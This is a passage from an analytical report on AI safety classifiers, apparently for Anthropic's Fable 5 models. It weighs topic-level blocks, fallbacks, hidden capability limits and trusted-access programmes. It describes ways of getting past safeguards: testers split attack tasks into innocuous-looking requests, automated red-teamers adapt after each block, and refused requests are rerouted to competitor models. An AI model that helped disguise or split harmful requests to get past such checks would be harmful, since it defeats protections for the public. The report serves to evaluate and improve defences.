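A user who gets a fallback loses the difference between Fable 5 and the older model, which varies enormously. For the giraffe question, the loss is close to nothing, since Opus 4.8 can answer it as well. The loss is bigger if the software doesn't pass the request on to the older model. In the unsigned test, the blocked questions produced an error message, and according to the write-up, one such error can halt a larger job shared among several AI agents. *‘Access versus catastrophe’* (Constantin, 2026) also mentions sessions that stopped mid-task.

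For research, the gap between the models matters more. In blinded comparisons, Anthropic's scientists preferred the molecular biology hypotheses of Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5, to those of Opus-class models about 80% of the time. The company also says its protein designers sped up parts of drug design about tenfold with Mythos 5. These are Anthropic's own figures, and the speed-up isn't a comparison with Opus 4.8. They still suggest that the block took the most away from users for whom the new model was the biggest improvement.

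Agents' Last Exam gives an independent figure for the gap, though not for biology. On the tasks that Fable 5 completed without interruption, it passed 22.8% and Opus 4.8 passed 15.8%. If the gap were the same on blocked tasks, a diverted user would lose about three in ten of the successes Fable 5 could have delivered. Nobody outside Anthropic could check that assumption, because the classifiers stopped them from running Fable 5 on those tasks.

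A count of false positives doesn't reflect these differences, since a student's homework question counts the same as a week of work on a drug candidate. Most of the blocks may have done little more than irritate users, and nearly all the serious harm may have fallen on a small number of research projects.

**Delays to research.** The complaints make delays plausible, but none of the tests or articles measures one. The dates give a rough idea of the wait. Anthropic loosened the biology block on 7 August, about eight weeks after launch, so people with everyday biology questions waited about as long as they might have if the release had been delayed. Everyone else could use the model during that time, except for the weeks in June when it was offline because of the export controls. Professional biologists waited longer. In August, Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional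 biology research and drug development.

Biologists therefore faced most of the disadvantages of an early release that mainly benefited others, although holding the model back would not have helped them any sooner.

**Refusals to security defenders.** The closest thing to a measurement is a test of a later model, reported in Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). Vals AI ran Terminal-Bench 2.1 with two older Claude models as fallbacks, which were used on 23 of 267 tasks, or about 9%. Counting those tasks as failures lowered the score from 85.02% to 79.03%, a difference of 16 tasks, so the fallback models must have completed 16 of the 23. Vals AI said refusals were still frequent on tasks close to biology or cybersecurity.

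Terminal-Bench covers many kinds of command-line tasks, so its average refusal rate presumably understates how often models refuse to help defenders, such as the people who protect a hospital's network. None of these sources reports how many vulnerabilities went unpatched because a model refused to help, and that number would be very hard to determine.

**Blocked users may move to less guarded models**, though this is the most speculative of the three consequences. If they turn to a competitor with weaker safeguards, the developer loses customers and the world may be no safer. Competing models performed closely enough to make switching realistic. On the tasks that Fable 5 completed itself in Agents' Last Exam, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did slightly better, with a pass rate of 23.8%.

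Claburn quotes the founder of Abliteration.ai, who predicted that in the long run people would not accept companies that control what information they can have. He has an interest in the prediction, because his company sells a service that removes models' guardrails. Usage figures from June wouldn't show whether he is right, because Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for everyone three days after launch, and a fall in use could be due to the suspension as easily as to the classifiers.

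### Election questions in 2024

Developers have also blocked whole topics unrelated to weapons, such as elections. During the 2024 elections, Google restricted its Gemini chatbot's answers about voting, parties and candidates. Gemini told users that it was still learning how to answer and suggested a Google search. The restriction also covered past elections. Neither Gemini nor Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot, would say who had won the 2020 US presidential election.

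Google was mainly protecting users from the chatbot's own mistakes, such as a wrong voting date, while Anthropic was worried that people would misuse correct answers. Users also lost less when Gemini turned them away. A voter could find the polling hours in seconds, usually from a better source than a chatbot, but a biologist whose request falls back to an older model has no equally good substitute, because the missing help is what made the new model valuable.

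In 2024, AI Forensics, a European non-profit that audits algorithms, checked how consistently chatbots blocked election questions. It found that Gemini blocked them fairly reliably, but that Copilot did so far more often in English than in some other European languages. A topic-level block should be one of the easiest filters to build, but Copilot's results show that a developer can still get it wrong, and that a user's protection may depend on the language they use. The unsigned test of Fable 5 used only English questions, so it can't show whether the biology block had a similar gap.

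### Removing the knowledge instead

Google and Anthropic both blocked traffic to and from models that had been trained on the subject. A developer can also leave the subject out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) removed documents about dual-use biology from the data used to train models with 6.9 billion parameters. On tests of knowledge about biological threats, the filtered models scored much lower than models trained on the unfiltered data, but they did about as well on unrelated tests.

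The filtered models also resisted relearning what had been removed, through up to 10,000 steps of further training on some 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. This matters most for models that anyone can download and retrain, because their users can leave out a separate classifier. If a model like Fable 5 were filtered this way, someone who got past its classifier would reach a model that knew little about biological threats. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information if a user put it in the prompt, so O'Brien and colleagues recommend combining data filtering with other defences.

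Filtering the training data would have solved some of the problems with Fable 5's launch and made others worse. A model that had never read about dangerous pathogens wouldn't react to a greeting, and it wouldn't need to turn away a question about giraffes if the data filter had left ordinary biology alone. But Anthropic wants to sell advanced biology to researchers it trusts. It can do that with one model by lifting the classifiers for them, whereas filtering would have required it to train a second model. Anthropic also couldn't have corrected an overly broad data filter within eight weeks by retraining a small classifier.

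## Does a topic-level block stop misuse better than a finer filter?

A topic-level block only has to detect that a request is about biology, while a finer filter has to distinguish dangerous biology requests from harmless ones. The block is therefore harder to fool and almost certainly stops more harmful requests. Whether it prevents more harm depends on how many disguised requests a finer filter would miss and how much the answers would help the people who sent them.

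### The case for blocking the subject

Four premises support a topic-level block:

1. The text of a request often doesn't show what the user wants the answer for.
2. People with harmful aims can present their work as ordinary research.
3. It is harder to disguise the subject of a request than its purpose.
4. A single miss could be catastrophic.

If all four are true, a filter that tries to judge purpose will do worst against the most capable attackers.

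The text of a request can reveal little about its purpose. Anthropic points out that scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. Someone planning to release the pathogen would also have to grow it, and might ask the same questions. Similarly, the snake-venom research behind the drug captopril would have looked much like research on a poison.

Sometimes even the user doesn't know what their work is for. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive science. If these researchers had used a chatbot, their requests would have contained no harmful intent for a classifier to detect.

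The same report, published in September, describes five recent cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported a weapon.

| Research | Why the purpose was unclear | What the classifiers did |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to how chikungunya virus spreads and evades immunity | It could help with vaccines or make the virus more dangerous | Blocked the grant application |
| Adaptation of bird flu to mammals | It could help detect a dangerous natural strain or create one | Confined the researcher to two weak models |
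| Immune evasion in the virus family that includes smallpox | The stated aim was to weaken the virus, but the findings could also help strengthen one | Let Opus 5 draft a grant application |
| A catalogue of venom molecules and a system for optimising them | The targets included both pain relief and paralysis | Let most of the work through |
| Redesign of toxins for a national research programme | Most of the work had a medical framing, but the researcher wanted progress reports kept vague | Let most of the work through |

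Anthropic banned the accounts but doesn't claim that any of these scientists intended harm. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the company couldn't determine whether the research was legitimate, and chose caution because missing a real threat could have severe consequences. In the chikungunya case, part of the suspicion came from the plan to do the work at a military institute, a kind of clue that most requests don't include.

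None of these cases involved Fable 5. The models in the last two cases had much narrower classifiers, which Anthropic designed mainly to keep novices from getting help with known weapons, so the classifiers worked as intended when they let the toxin research through. Fable 5's rules cover virology, toxicology and molecular design, so they would probably have blocked all five projects.

The last three cases may not be misses. If the scientists were doing what they said, the narrow filter correctly allowed the work, and a topic-level block would have added three false positives. Nobody outside those laboratories knows whether they were, so we can't use the cases to compare the filters' recall. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

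The narrower classifiers also did well on the research they were built to stop. They blocked every exchange about the chikungunya application that first triggered them. The bird-flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages over several weeks, but only with Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that these models mainly gave clerical help with analysing data and planning studies. A topic-level block might have stopped that help but would have added little protection.

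### The case for a finer filter

The main argument against a topic-level block is that most of the requests it stops couldn't help anyone build a weapon. Anthropic's August update reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%, and the company says the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research. If it still catches all of that research, harmful and dual-use requests made up at most about 15% of the fallbacks before the update, and the rest were requests Anthropic now thinks are safe to answer.

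This estimate may be too low, because some professional biologists had probably stopped using Fable 5 by August, which would have left fewer dual-use requests to block. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* described the 85% reduction more narrowly, as applying to benign questions about elementary biology and medicine. If the figure covers only those questions, it doesn't measure their share of all fallbacks.

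Older models can also answer many of the blocked questions. In the GPQA Diamond results that The Batch collected, Opus 4.8 stood in for Fable 5 on blocked questions, and its correct answers made up about 38% of the test. Fable 5 answered about 56% of the test correctly, so the classifiers blocked at most about 44%. This means Opus 4.8 got at least about 85% of the blocked questions right. On those questions, blocking Fable 5 barely hindered an attacker who could use the older model. Exam questions are a poor guide to laboratory work, though, where the difference between the models is probably larger.

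A large project also includes work outside the blocked subject. Someone developing a weapon might need help with statistics, software or buying equipment, which a biology filter wouldn't flag. The threat report describes a Russia-based buyer who used Claude to obtain goods with both civilian and military uses. Each request for a price, a supplier or a tender document looked mundane.

Defenders of the topic-level block can reply that the scientific parts of a biology project are still recognizable as biology after someone splits it up. A topic-level block stops all of these parts, while a finer filter allows the ones that look innocent.

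A test of Fable 5.1's security safeguards supports this reply. According to Anthropic's system card, the testing company Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get the model to reproduce attacks on publicly known software flaws. It reported 11 possible successes, one of which was work that Anthropic's rules allow. In the other ten, the testers had split the task into requests that were each defensive or educational, and the classifiers let them through. When the testers stated the overall goal, the classifiers blocked the request.

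However, six of the ten attempts produced no working attack, and the other four succeeded only because a second, less capable model did the critical steps. Anthropic expects that less capable models could have produced similar results without Fable 5.1, but it doesn't report testing this. If Anthropic is right, a topic-level block would have stopped the requests without preventing much harm.

Blocked users can also switch to another company's model. In the chikungunya case, the researchers used a platform that sent requests to a competitor's model if Claude would refuse them. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the platform, but the operator returned within days. Harmless users leave too. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, the founder of a company that routes requests between models said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the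 interventions.

Anthropic answers that Fable 5 could give a malicious user help that isn't available anywhere else. If so, a malicious user who switched models would get worse help. The block would then have a benefit, but only for the most advanced work, which a good finer filter would also try to stop.

### What the disagreement depends on

The tradeoff can be written as an inequality. A topic-level block does more good than a finer filter if

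N × (f − b) × (s − w) > H × c.

N is the number of harmful projects people attempt. The chance that a project gets the help it needs is f with the finer filter and b with the topic-level block. The expected harm from a project is s with the strongest model's help and w with the best alternative the attacker can find. H is the number of extra harmless requests that the topic-level block stops, and c is the average loss from stopping one.

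The argument about disguise concerns f − b, and the argument about older models and competitors concerns s − w. The two differences are multiplied, so the block is useless if either is zero. For example, even a perfect block on questions that any model can answer prevents no harm. But if s is high enough, a small difference between the filters could justify many thousands of false positives.

Researchers disagree about how high s is. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report that tries to convert tests of AI models into estimates of risk, says experts differ considerably on how seriously to take the threat, especially from people acting alone. The expected harm also depends on protections outside the model. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes nine measures proposed by the research organisation RAND, including restrictions on access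 to materials as well as information. If an attacker can get instructions but not the materials, a harmful request that the classifier misses does less damage.

A developer also has to make this decision separately for each part of a subject. For school biology, s − w is almost zero, so even a very cautious developer gains nothing by blocking it. For advanced virology, s − w could be large. The two finer filters that Anthropic introduced in 2026 both divide a subject in roughly this way.

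### Four categories for security

Fable 5's security rules sort requests into prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use.

**Ransomware**, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, is prohibited, so the classifier should block any request to write it, no matter who asks. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly do some of the other things in the prohibited category, such as testing whether an attack can avoid detection. It prohibits them anyway because they are common in real attacks and can do a lot of damage.

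Penetration testing is a high-risk dual-use activity. The classifier can't check whether the system's owner has agreed to a test, so it should block ordinary users' requests for help with one. For high-risk dual-use requests, the finer filter behaves like a topic-level block.

The classifier should allow debugging, which is benign unless the program is malware. Debugging malware is prohibited, but taking it apart to learn how it works is benign. The classifier therefore has to assess both what the program does and what the user wants done to it.

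The rule for finding software vulnerabilities was harder to apply. At Fable 5's launch, finding a flaw counted as low-risk if other widely available models or tools could find it, and high-risk if they couldn't. To follow this rule exactly, a classifier would have to estimate how hard a flaw is to find before anyone has found it.

With Fable 5.1, Anthropic replaced this with a distinction that is easier to see. The model may look for vulnerabilities in source code, which programmers write, but not in compiled binaries, the form in which software runs on a computer. Defenders usually have their own source code, while attackers often have only the binary. Anthropic admits that some people have harmless reasons to examine binaries, and the new rule blocks them too.

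The system also first checks the topic, as OpenAI's does for biology. A probe sends anything related to security to a separate classifier, which helps decide whether to block it.

### The August rewrite for biology

Anthropic narrowed the biology block by changing the classifier's rules and training it again. The company describes the process in these steps:

1. Over several weeks, it rewrote the classifier's constitution and added detailed exceptions for benign uses.
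2. It asked a range of experts inside and outside the company to comment on the changes.
3. It produced new training data based on the revised constitution.
4. It retrained the classifier on those data.
5. It checked that the new classifier still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research, while allowing more benign requests.

Fable 5 could then help more people interpret lab results, understand symptoms and study biology. It could also give health professionals more help with clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a less capable model, by then Opus 5.

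The new boundary mostly separates everyday and clinical questions from professional research. That difference usually shows in the text, unlike the difference between a virologist making a vaccine and one making a weapon. Anthropic narrowed the blocked topic so that fewer people with harmless questions would be blocked, but it didn't solve the problem of hidden intent.

The change affected users of some products much more than users of others. Anthropic reported how much total fallbacks, including those unrelated to biology, fell in four of its products. If biology fallbacks fell by 85% in each product and other fallbacks stayed the same, dividing a product's total percentage reduction by 85% gives biology's share of its fallbacks before the update.

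| Product | Reduction in all fallbacks | Implied share from biology before the update |
|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai, the chat site | 67% | 79% |
| Cowork, for office tasks | 55% | 65% |
| Claude Code, for programming | 17% | 20% |
| Developer platform | 7% | 8% |

The shares in the last column are rough because the 85% figure is an average across products. They still suggest that biology caused most of the interruptions in ordinary chat but few in programming. A programmer whose work often set off the security classifier would hardly have noticed the August update.

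### Better classifiers and looser rules

The September update dealt with security. Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5.1 first describes the result as 60% fewer false positives, but later says Claude Code users can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the security safeguards. These measures differ because interventions include correct blocks as well as mistaken ones.

Part of the reduction came from allowing Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities. Blocking a search for a hard-to-find flaw was correct under the old rules, but under the new ones it would be a mistake if the user supplied source code.

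Anthropic doesn't report how much of the reduction came from the new rule. Suppose there were 100 interventions before the update and 40 after it. If 50 of the 100 were for searches that the new rule allows, the other 50 fell to 40, an improvement of 20%. If 10 were for such searches, the other 90 fell to 40, an improvement of about 56%. Both splits are invented, but the published figure fits either one.

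One test in the system card separates the two effects better. Anthropic sampled security-related traffic from two older models and had a language model pick out sessions that were purely defensive. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5. The old rules were also meant to allow work such as secure coding and fixing known flaws, so this is a reduction in real false positives. Fable 5.1 still blocked more of this work than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5.

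The new rule may have helped even here, since Anthropic partly credits its revised policy for the improvement. Finding a flaw and fixing one often involve reading the same code, so a classifier can more easily allow people to fix flaws when it no longer has to stop them from finding flaws.

The August update also mixes two changes. Anthropic says the biology classifier got better at telling benign requests from dual-use ones, and that its boundary moved to allow more requests within the safety margin. Telling requests apart better needn't make the classifier easier to evade, but moving the boundary could.

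### Did the narrower filters become easier to evade?

Anthropic hasn't published an answer for biology. The August post has no figure for evasion resistance before or after the update. Checking that a classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful content doesn't show how well it works when people try to get past it.

The bell-curve model from earlier shows how much this could matter. At a threshold of 1.65, the classifier flags 4.9% of harmless requests and catches 91% of disguised harmful ones. Reducing false positives by 85% lowers the first figure to about 0.74%. A developer could do this in two ways:

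- **Raise the threshold to about 2.44.** Recall on disguised requests then falls to 71%, and an attacker needs between three and four tries per success, on average, instead of 11.
- **Train a better classifier.** If training moves harmful scores about 0.8 further from harmless ones, the developer can raise the threshold by the same amount and keep recall at 91%.

Harmless users would see the same improvement either way. Testing only undisguised harmful requests would show almost no difference, because recall on those stays above 99% in both cases. Only a test with disguised requests would show whether the developer had given up resistance to evasion.

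Later publications don't supply the missing evidence. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with the same biology safeguards as Fable 5. The new system card has a section on the robustness of the security safeguards but none on the robustness of the biology safeguards. In the announcement, Anthropic claims "robust protection against genuine threats" but gives no figure. The monitoring system that BusinessToday described in October flags conversations for later review rather than blocking them, so its detection rates don't measure the classifier's performance.

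The threat report found no biological misuse of Fable 5 between its launch and August. This is weak evidence that the safeguards worked, since the model was new and offline for part of that time. The narrower classifier was also in use for only the last few weeks of the period.

According to The Hacker News (2026), Fable 5's broad classifier at launch stopped the model from making any progress on a set of offensive security tasks when nobody tried to evade it. Fable 5.1's classifiers also got a perfect score on Anthropic's collection of harmful security requests. Because both systems got the best possible result, these tests can't show whether one is harder to evade than the other.

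Anthropic therefore also ran its automated red-teamer, which adapts after each block, against Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, with eight runs per model. It retested Fable 5 because it had revised the tasks since that model's launch. The tasks included ransomware, large-scale data theft and self-replicating software. Anthropic found Fable 5.1 "comparably robust" to Fable 5.

Other outside tests also found few weaknesses. The testing company 10a Labs sent Fable 5.1 more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing that could be used as a weapon. Gray Swan, another tester, used an automated attacker to try to get answers to 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions. The attacker got useful answers to two, both dual-use.

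This is the best evidence so far that a finer filter can block fewer harmless requests without becoming noticeably easier to evade. But Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin at the same time, so extra caution on some requests may have made up for weaker protection on others. And the automated tasks covered activities that both models' rules forbid, so they couldn't measure what attackers gain from the vulnerability searches that Fable 5.1 now allows.

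### Limiting the answers instead of the questions

A developer can also restrict what users receive. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* argues that the greatest risk comes from giving people direct access to a powerful model, which they can try to steer towards harmful uses. The risk is much lower if they receive only certain outputs, such as a security alert or a software patch.

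Claude Security lets users request only a few things, so the developer doesn't have to infer their intentions from a conversation. It scans a customer's code and suggests patches for a person to review. Every Claude Enterprise customer can use it, even though it runs on Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards than Fable 5.1.

Some risk remains, since attackers can sometimes work out how to exploit a flaw by studying the patch. The approach would also be harder to apply in biology. A patch mainly helps the people who run the software, but a new protein design or a method for growing a virus could help both a drug company and a weapons programme.

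## What should happen to a flagged request?

When a classifier flags a request to a general chatbot, the developer can refuse to answer, pass the request to an older model, weaken the answer without telling the user, or answer and investigate later. It can also loosen the safeguards for vetted users so that the classifier interrupts them less. A mistaken flag harms the user much more under some of these responses than under others, and that harm affects how many requests the developer should flag.

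### How the cost of a flag sets the threshold

Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, B the cost of wrongly blocking a harmless request, and H the harm from answering a harmful one. Blocking has an expected cost of (1 − p)B, because it does damage only if the request was harmless. Answering has an expected cost of pH. Blocking is therefore better when

p > B / (B + H).

The probability of harm, p, has to reflect how rare harmful requests are, so a classifier score of 0.6 doesn't mean a 60% chance of harm.

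If H is 1,000 and B is 1, the developer should block any request with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. If an answer from an older model spares a harmless user four-fifths of the loss from being blocked, B falls to 0.2 and the threshold falls to about 0.02%. The developer would then accept up to 5,000 mistaken flags to stop one harmful request, instead of 1,000.

That calculation assumes that fallback prevents all the harm, but the older model may help a harmful user too. If its answer does harm h, fallback prevents only H − h, and the rule becomes

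p > B / (B + H − h).

With B at 0.2, the threshold is about 0.022% when h is 100. It rises to 0.1%, the same as for an outright refusal, when h is 800, and to 0.2% when h is 900. Fallback justifies flagging more requests than refusal does only if the older model preserves a larger share of the benefit to harmless users than of the harm.

A developer can also use two thresholds, one for falling back and a higher one for refusing. With h at 100, the cheapest responses are:

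| Probability that the request is harmful | Cheapest response |
|---|---|
| Below 0.022% | Answer with the newest model |
| 0.022% to 0.79% | Fall back to the older model |
| Above 0.79% | Refuse |

The middle band shrinks as h rises and disappears at h = 800, where the older model keeps 80% of both the harm and the benefit.

Fable 5's safeguards work roughly this way. Some classifiers trigger fallback, and a narrower set blocks requests about chemical and biological weapons outright. Anthropic has put this narrower set on all its recent frontier models.

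### Refusal and visible fallback

If a flagged request is refused, a harmless user gets nothing. An attacker learns that the classifier caught the request and can change it and try again. If the response names the classifier, a legitimate programmer can handle the error properly, but an attacker also learns which safeguard to try to evade.

Visible fallback gives an attacker the same information plus an older model's answer. Harmless users lose less, provided they get that answer. In Claude's apps, the switch is automatic and a notice names the model that replied. Software that calls the model directly gets a refusal unless its developers have written their own fallback or turned on Anthropic's. A false positive can therefore leave a company's customers with either no answer or a lower-quality one, depending on how the software was configured.

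How much protection fallback gives depends on what the older model can do. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a product page from autumn 2026, lists scores for an Opus model with its safeguards off alongside those of two models that the company restricts to vetted users.

| Test | Mythos 5.2 | Opus 5.5, no safeguards | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyScenarioBench (cybersecurity) | 76.3% | 67.6% | 61.7% |
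| CVE Rediscovery (cybersecurity) | 89.6% | 81.3% | 78.3% |
| Protein binder design | 85.1% | 82.6% | 79.1% |

Without safeguards, Opus 5.5 beat Mythos 5.1 on all three tests. A developer that sent flagged requests to an unguarded Opus 5.5 would give users slightly more ability than it was restricting in Mythos 5.1. The fallback model therefore needs its own classifiers, and a harmless request that also triggers those is still refused.

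The developer can instead send the request to a weaker model. This reduces h, but it also raises B, because harmless users get a worse answer. When Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 in September, it had Opus 4.8 take over the security tasks and the newer Opus 5 take over the biology tasks. The company doesn't explain why it chose different models for the two subjects.

### Hidden safeguards on AI development

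Anthropic originally planned not to tell users when it limited Fable 5's help with developing rival frontier language models, for example by building the systems that train them or designing specialised chips. According to the system card published with the model on 9 June, Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less capably. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, quotes a passage from the original card that lists the possible methods as changing the prompt, steering the model's internal activity and making small adjustments to its weights.

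Anthropic said that people can probe visible safeguards, and it argued for hiding them on the grounds that hidden ones can have narrower targets and "very few false positives". *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the full statement.

In the bell-curve model, if attackers don't know when the classifier has caught them and so never adapt, the developer can leave the threshold at 3 and avoid the 37-fold increase in false positives that would come with lowering it to 1.65.

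But this assumes the most favorable conditions for secrecy. Anthropic most wanted to stop AI developers, who measure model quality for a living and might well notice that Fable 5's work had got worse. The company had also announced the safeguards in a public document, so rivals knew to look for them.

Hiding a safeguard also makes each mistake more harmful. A researcher who gets a refusal can use another tool, while one who gets a deliberately weak answer may build on it. If that raises B from 1 to 5, the threshold rises from 0.1% to about 0.5%, so the developer should be more confident of harm before weakening an answer than before refusing. Users also can't report mistakes they don't know about. Famulare could file his bug report about the greeting only because he saw the model change.

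The harm extends to people whose requests the classifier never flags. Once users know that Fable 5 may be giving weakened answers, they can't tell whether a disappointing answer about AI research is one of them.

Protests began within hours of the release. Goldman reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026) that the critics included AI safety experts who usually side with the company. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, said it was appalling to lose access "in an under the table fashion". *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, accepted that Anthropic was within its power to run the visible biology and security filters, but called the hidden ones the damaging part.

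Anthropic reversed the decision within about two days of the launch. Flagged requests about AI development now fall back to an Opus model with a notice, as flagged requests about biology and security do.

The estimate of 0.03% of traffic comes from the original system card and covers the hidden safeguards. Goldman reported the same number. The similar figure of 0.05% comes from Constitutional Classifiers++. Anthropic had warned that false positives might rise with the visible version, but the revised system card gives no share of traffic for it, so nobody outside the company can tell how much they rose.

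Making the safeguards visible answered only some of the critics. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering others, which would increase its power over them. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, said the policy strengthened the argument that companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Willison wanted the company to drop this category of refusals.

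These objections concern H. Anthropic says it worries about speeding up developers whose safeguards may not match the risks, but admits it is unsure how severe those risks are. Its estimate of H is hard to trust because the same safeguard also protects it from competitors. The threshold depends heavily on H. With fallback and B at 0.2, a developer that reduces H from 1,000 to 10 should raise the threshold from 0.02% to about 2%.

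### Answering now and reviewing later

A developer can also answer a flagged request, keep a record and act against the account if a reviewer finds misuse. Harmless users get their answers straight away, and an attacker doesn't learn that the request was flagged until the developer acts. But the attacker gets the answer too, so this works only against projects that need continued help.

Closing an account by mistake harms a user far more than blocking one request. Suppose we score that harm at 500, and the harm of leaving a harmful user's account open at 1,000. The formula then gives a threshold of 500/1,500, or about 33%. In the earlier illustration of rare harmful requests, fewer than 2% of flags were correct, so a single flag falls far below that threshold. The developer needs a pattern of behaviour or a person's judgement to justify a ban.

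It also needs to keep the conversations, which affects every user, including those who never set off a classifier. When Anthropic introduced 30-day retention for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it promised not to train models on the data, to log every time a person looked at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, written for corporate customers, raises a different worry, that "safety monitoring" and "potential government visibility" are now closely associated. A company with trade secrets or patient records may object to any copy being kept, however carefully Anthropic handles it.

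Anthropic planned to introduce a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in stages from the autumn of 2026. Automated monitoring still runs, but the data stay in cloud storage that the customer controls, and by default the customer's own staff do any human review. This should work well when a bank wants to catch a rogue employee, but it would work badly if the organisation itself were the problem, because the reviewers would answer to the people they were meant to catch.

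Until the system is ready, Anthropic lets eligible customers use Fable 5.1 without any retention, so it doesn't have the records it wanted from those customers for detecting attacks.

### Trusted access

Refusal, fallback and later review don't depend on who the user is. In 2024 the AI safety researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris proposed offering two versions of the service, one that refuses readily and another for verified customers. Anthropic and OpenAI now both run similar programmes.

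Verifying a user changes p, the chance that their request is harmful. A request to attack a server might have a 0.2% chance of being harmful when it comes from an unknown user, and 0.002% when it comes from a testing firm that the developer has checked. With H at 1,000 and B at 1, the developer should block the unknown user and help the firm, even if their requests are identical.

#### Anthropic's security programme

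Anthropic first gave access to its strongest security models through an invitation-only programme, Project Glasswing. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), the programme started with about 50 participants, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Google, and in June Anthropic added 150 organisations in fields such as power, water and healthcare. At that point, a week before it released Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that it had not built the safeguards needed for a wider release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either.

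Anyone with a paid account can apply to the newer Cyber Verification Program. The October 2026 rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* divide the program into three tiers.

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to break-ins, confirming vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations | No default limit | Two days |
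| Red Team Access | Authorized penetration tests, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Individuals prove who they are with a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, and organisations also supply registration details. Applicants for Red Team Access must also provide evidence of their work. An in-house team, for example, must show that its company has a security programme and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves every test. Anthropic and the US government together review each application for Specialized Access.

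The tiers loosen the classifiers without removing them. Extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious purpose remain forbidden at every tier. Approved users may still encounter false positives, and the biology safeguards stay in place.

Approval can be quick. A post on the security site AppSec Santa (2026) describes how Claude blocked the writer's work in the morning and Anthropic approved him for an earlier version of the programme that afternoon. But by October, applications for Red Team Access were taking longer than the two-week target because of high demand.

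#### Biology, and OpenAI's programme

Biologists waited longer for access to Mythos models. In August, Anthropic was offering scientists up to $50,000 in credits per project, but researchers in biology and chemistry were still limited to Opus models for that work. By September, the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic set up with the US government, had only its first participants. They got Mythos 5.1 with safeguards suited to professional research, while its other safeguards stayed on. By late November, life scientists could apply for access to Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's descriptions give no enrolment figures for either verification programme, so Glasswing's roughly 200 organisations are still the clearest measure of reach.

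OpenAI's version is called Trusted Access for Cyber. AppSec Santa reports that OpenAI limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders at the end of April 2026, about two weeks after Anthropic's security programme began.

### Objections to trusted access

The checks are easiest for established organisations to pass. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with professional certificates, and a recent report or client reference. A new firm can't meet those conditions, however skilled its founders are. Independent researchers can get only Defense Access, which doesn't cover penetration testing.

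Access also depended on location. In September, Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations, though it was working with the US government to include international partners. A foreign vaccine laboratory would have had to use an Opus model for work that an American competitor could do with Mythos.

People can also miss out on verification because of the software they use. In *Anthropic Cybersecurity Verification Program*, a thread on the support forum for the programming tool Cursor, a user asks how to join and learns that the option is available to enterprise teams but not individual plans.

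Trusted access can make things worse for testers who don't have it. Suppose that users send a million requests for help with penetration tests, of which 500 (0.05%) are harmful. If the developer's threshold for refusing such requests is 0.1% harmful, it should answer them all. But if verified firms then move 800,000 of the harmless requests to their own programme, 0.25% of the remaining 200,000 are harmful. The developer should now refuse those, even though the unverified testers are asking for the same things as before.

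A user who wants fewer interruptions has to give up anonymity. The contractor Persona holds the ID documents and selfies instead of Anthropic, but Anthropic sets the rules for how Persona uses them and how long it keeps them. The trade site Techzine notes that an identity check can also produce a template of the user's face, which some jurisdictions treat as biometric data. Identity checks could deter people with good reasons for caution, such as a researcher who studies a government's spyware.

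Going without identity checks also has a drawback. The export controls in June applied to foreign users, but Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it couldn't quickly tell who was foreign.

An attacker who takes over a verified account faces weaker classifiers. Suppose thieves control one in every 1,000 verified accounts, use them as much as the other account holders use theirs, and send only harmful requests. Then 0.1% of the programme's requests are harmful, which is enough to reach the threshold for blocking and cancel the benefit of verification.

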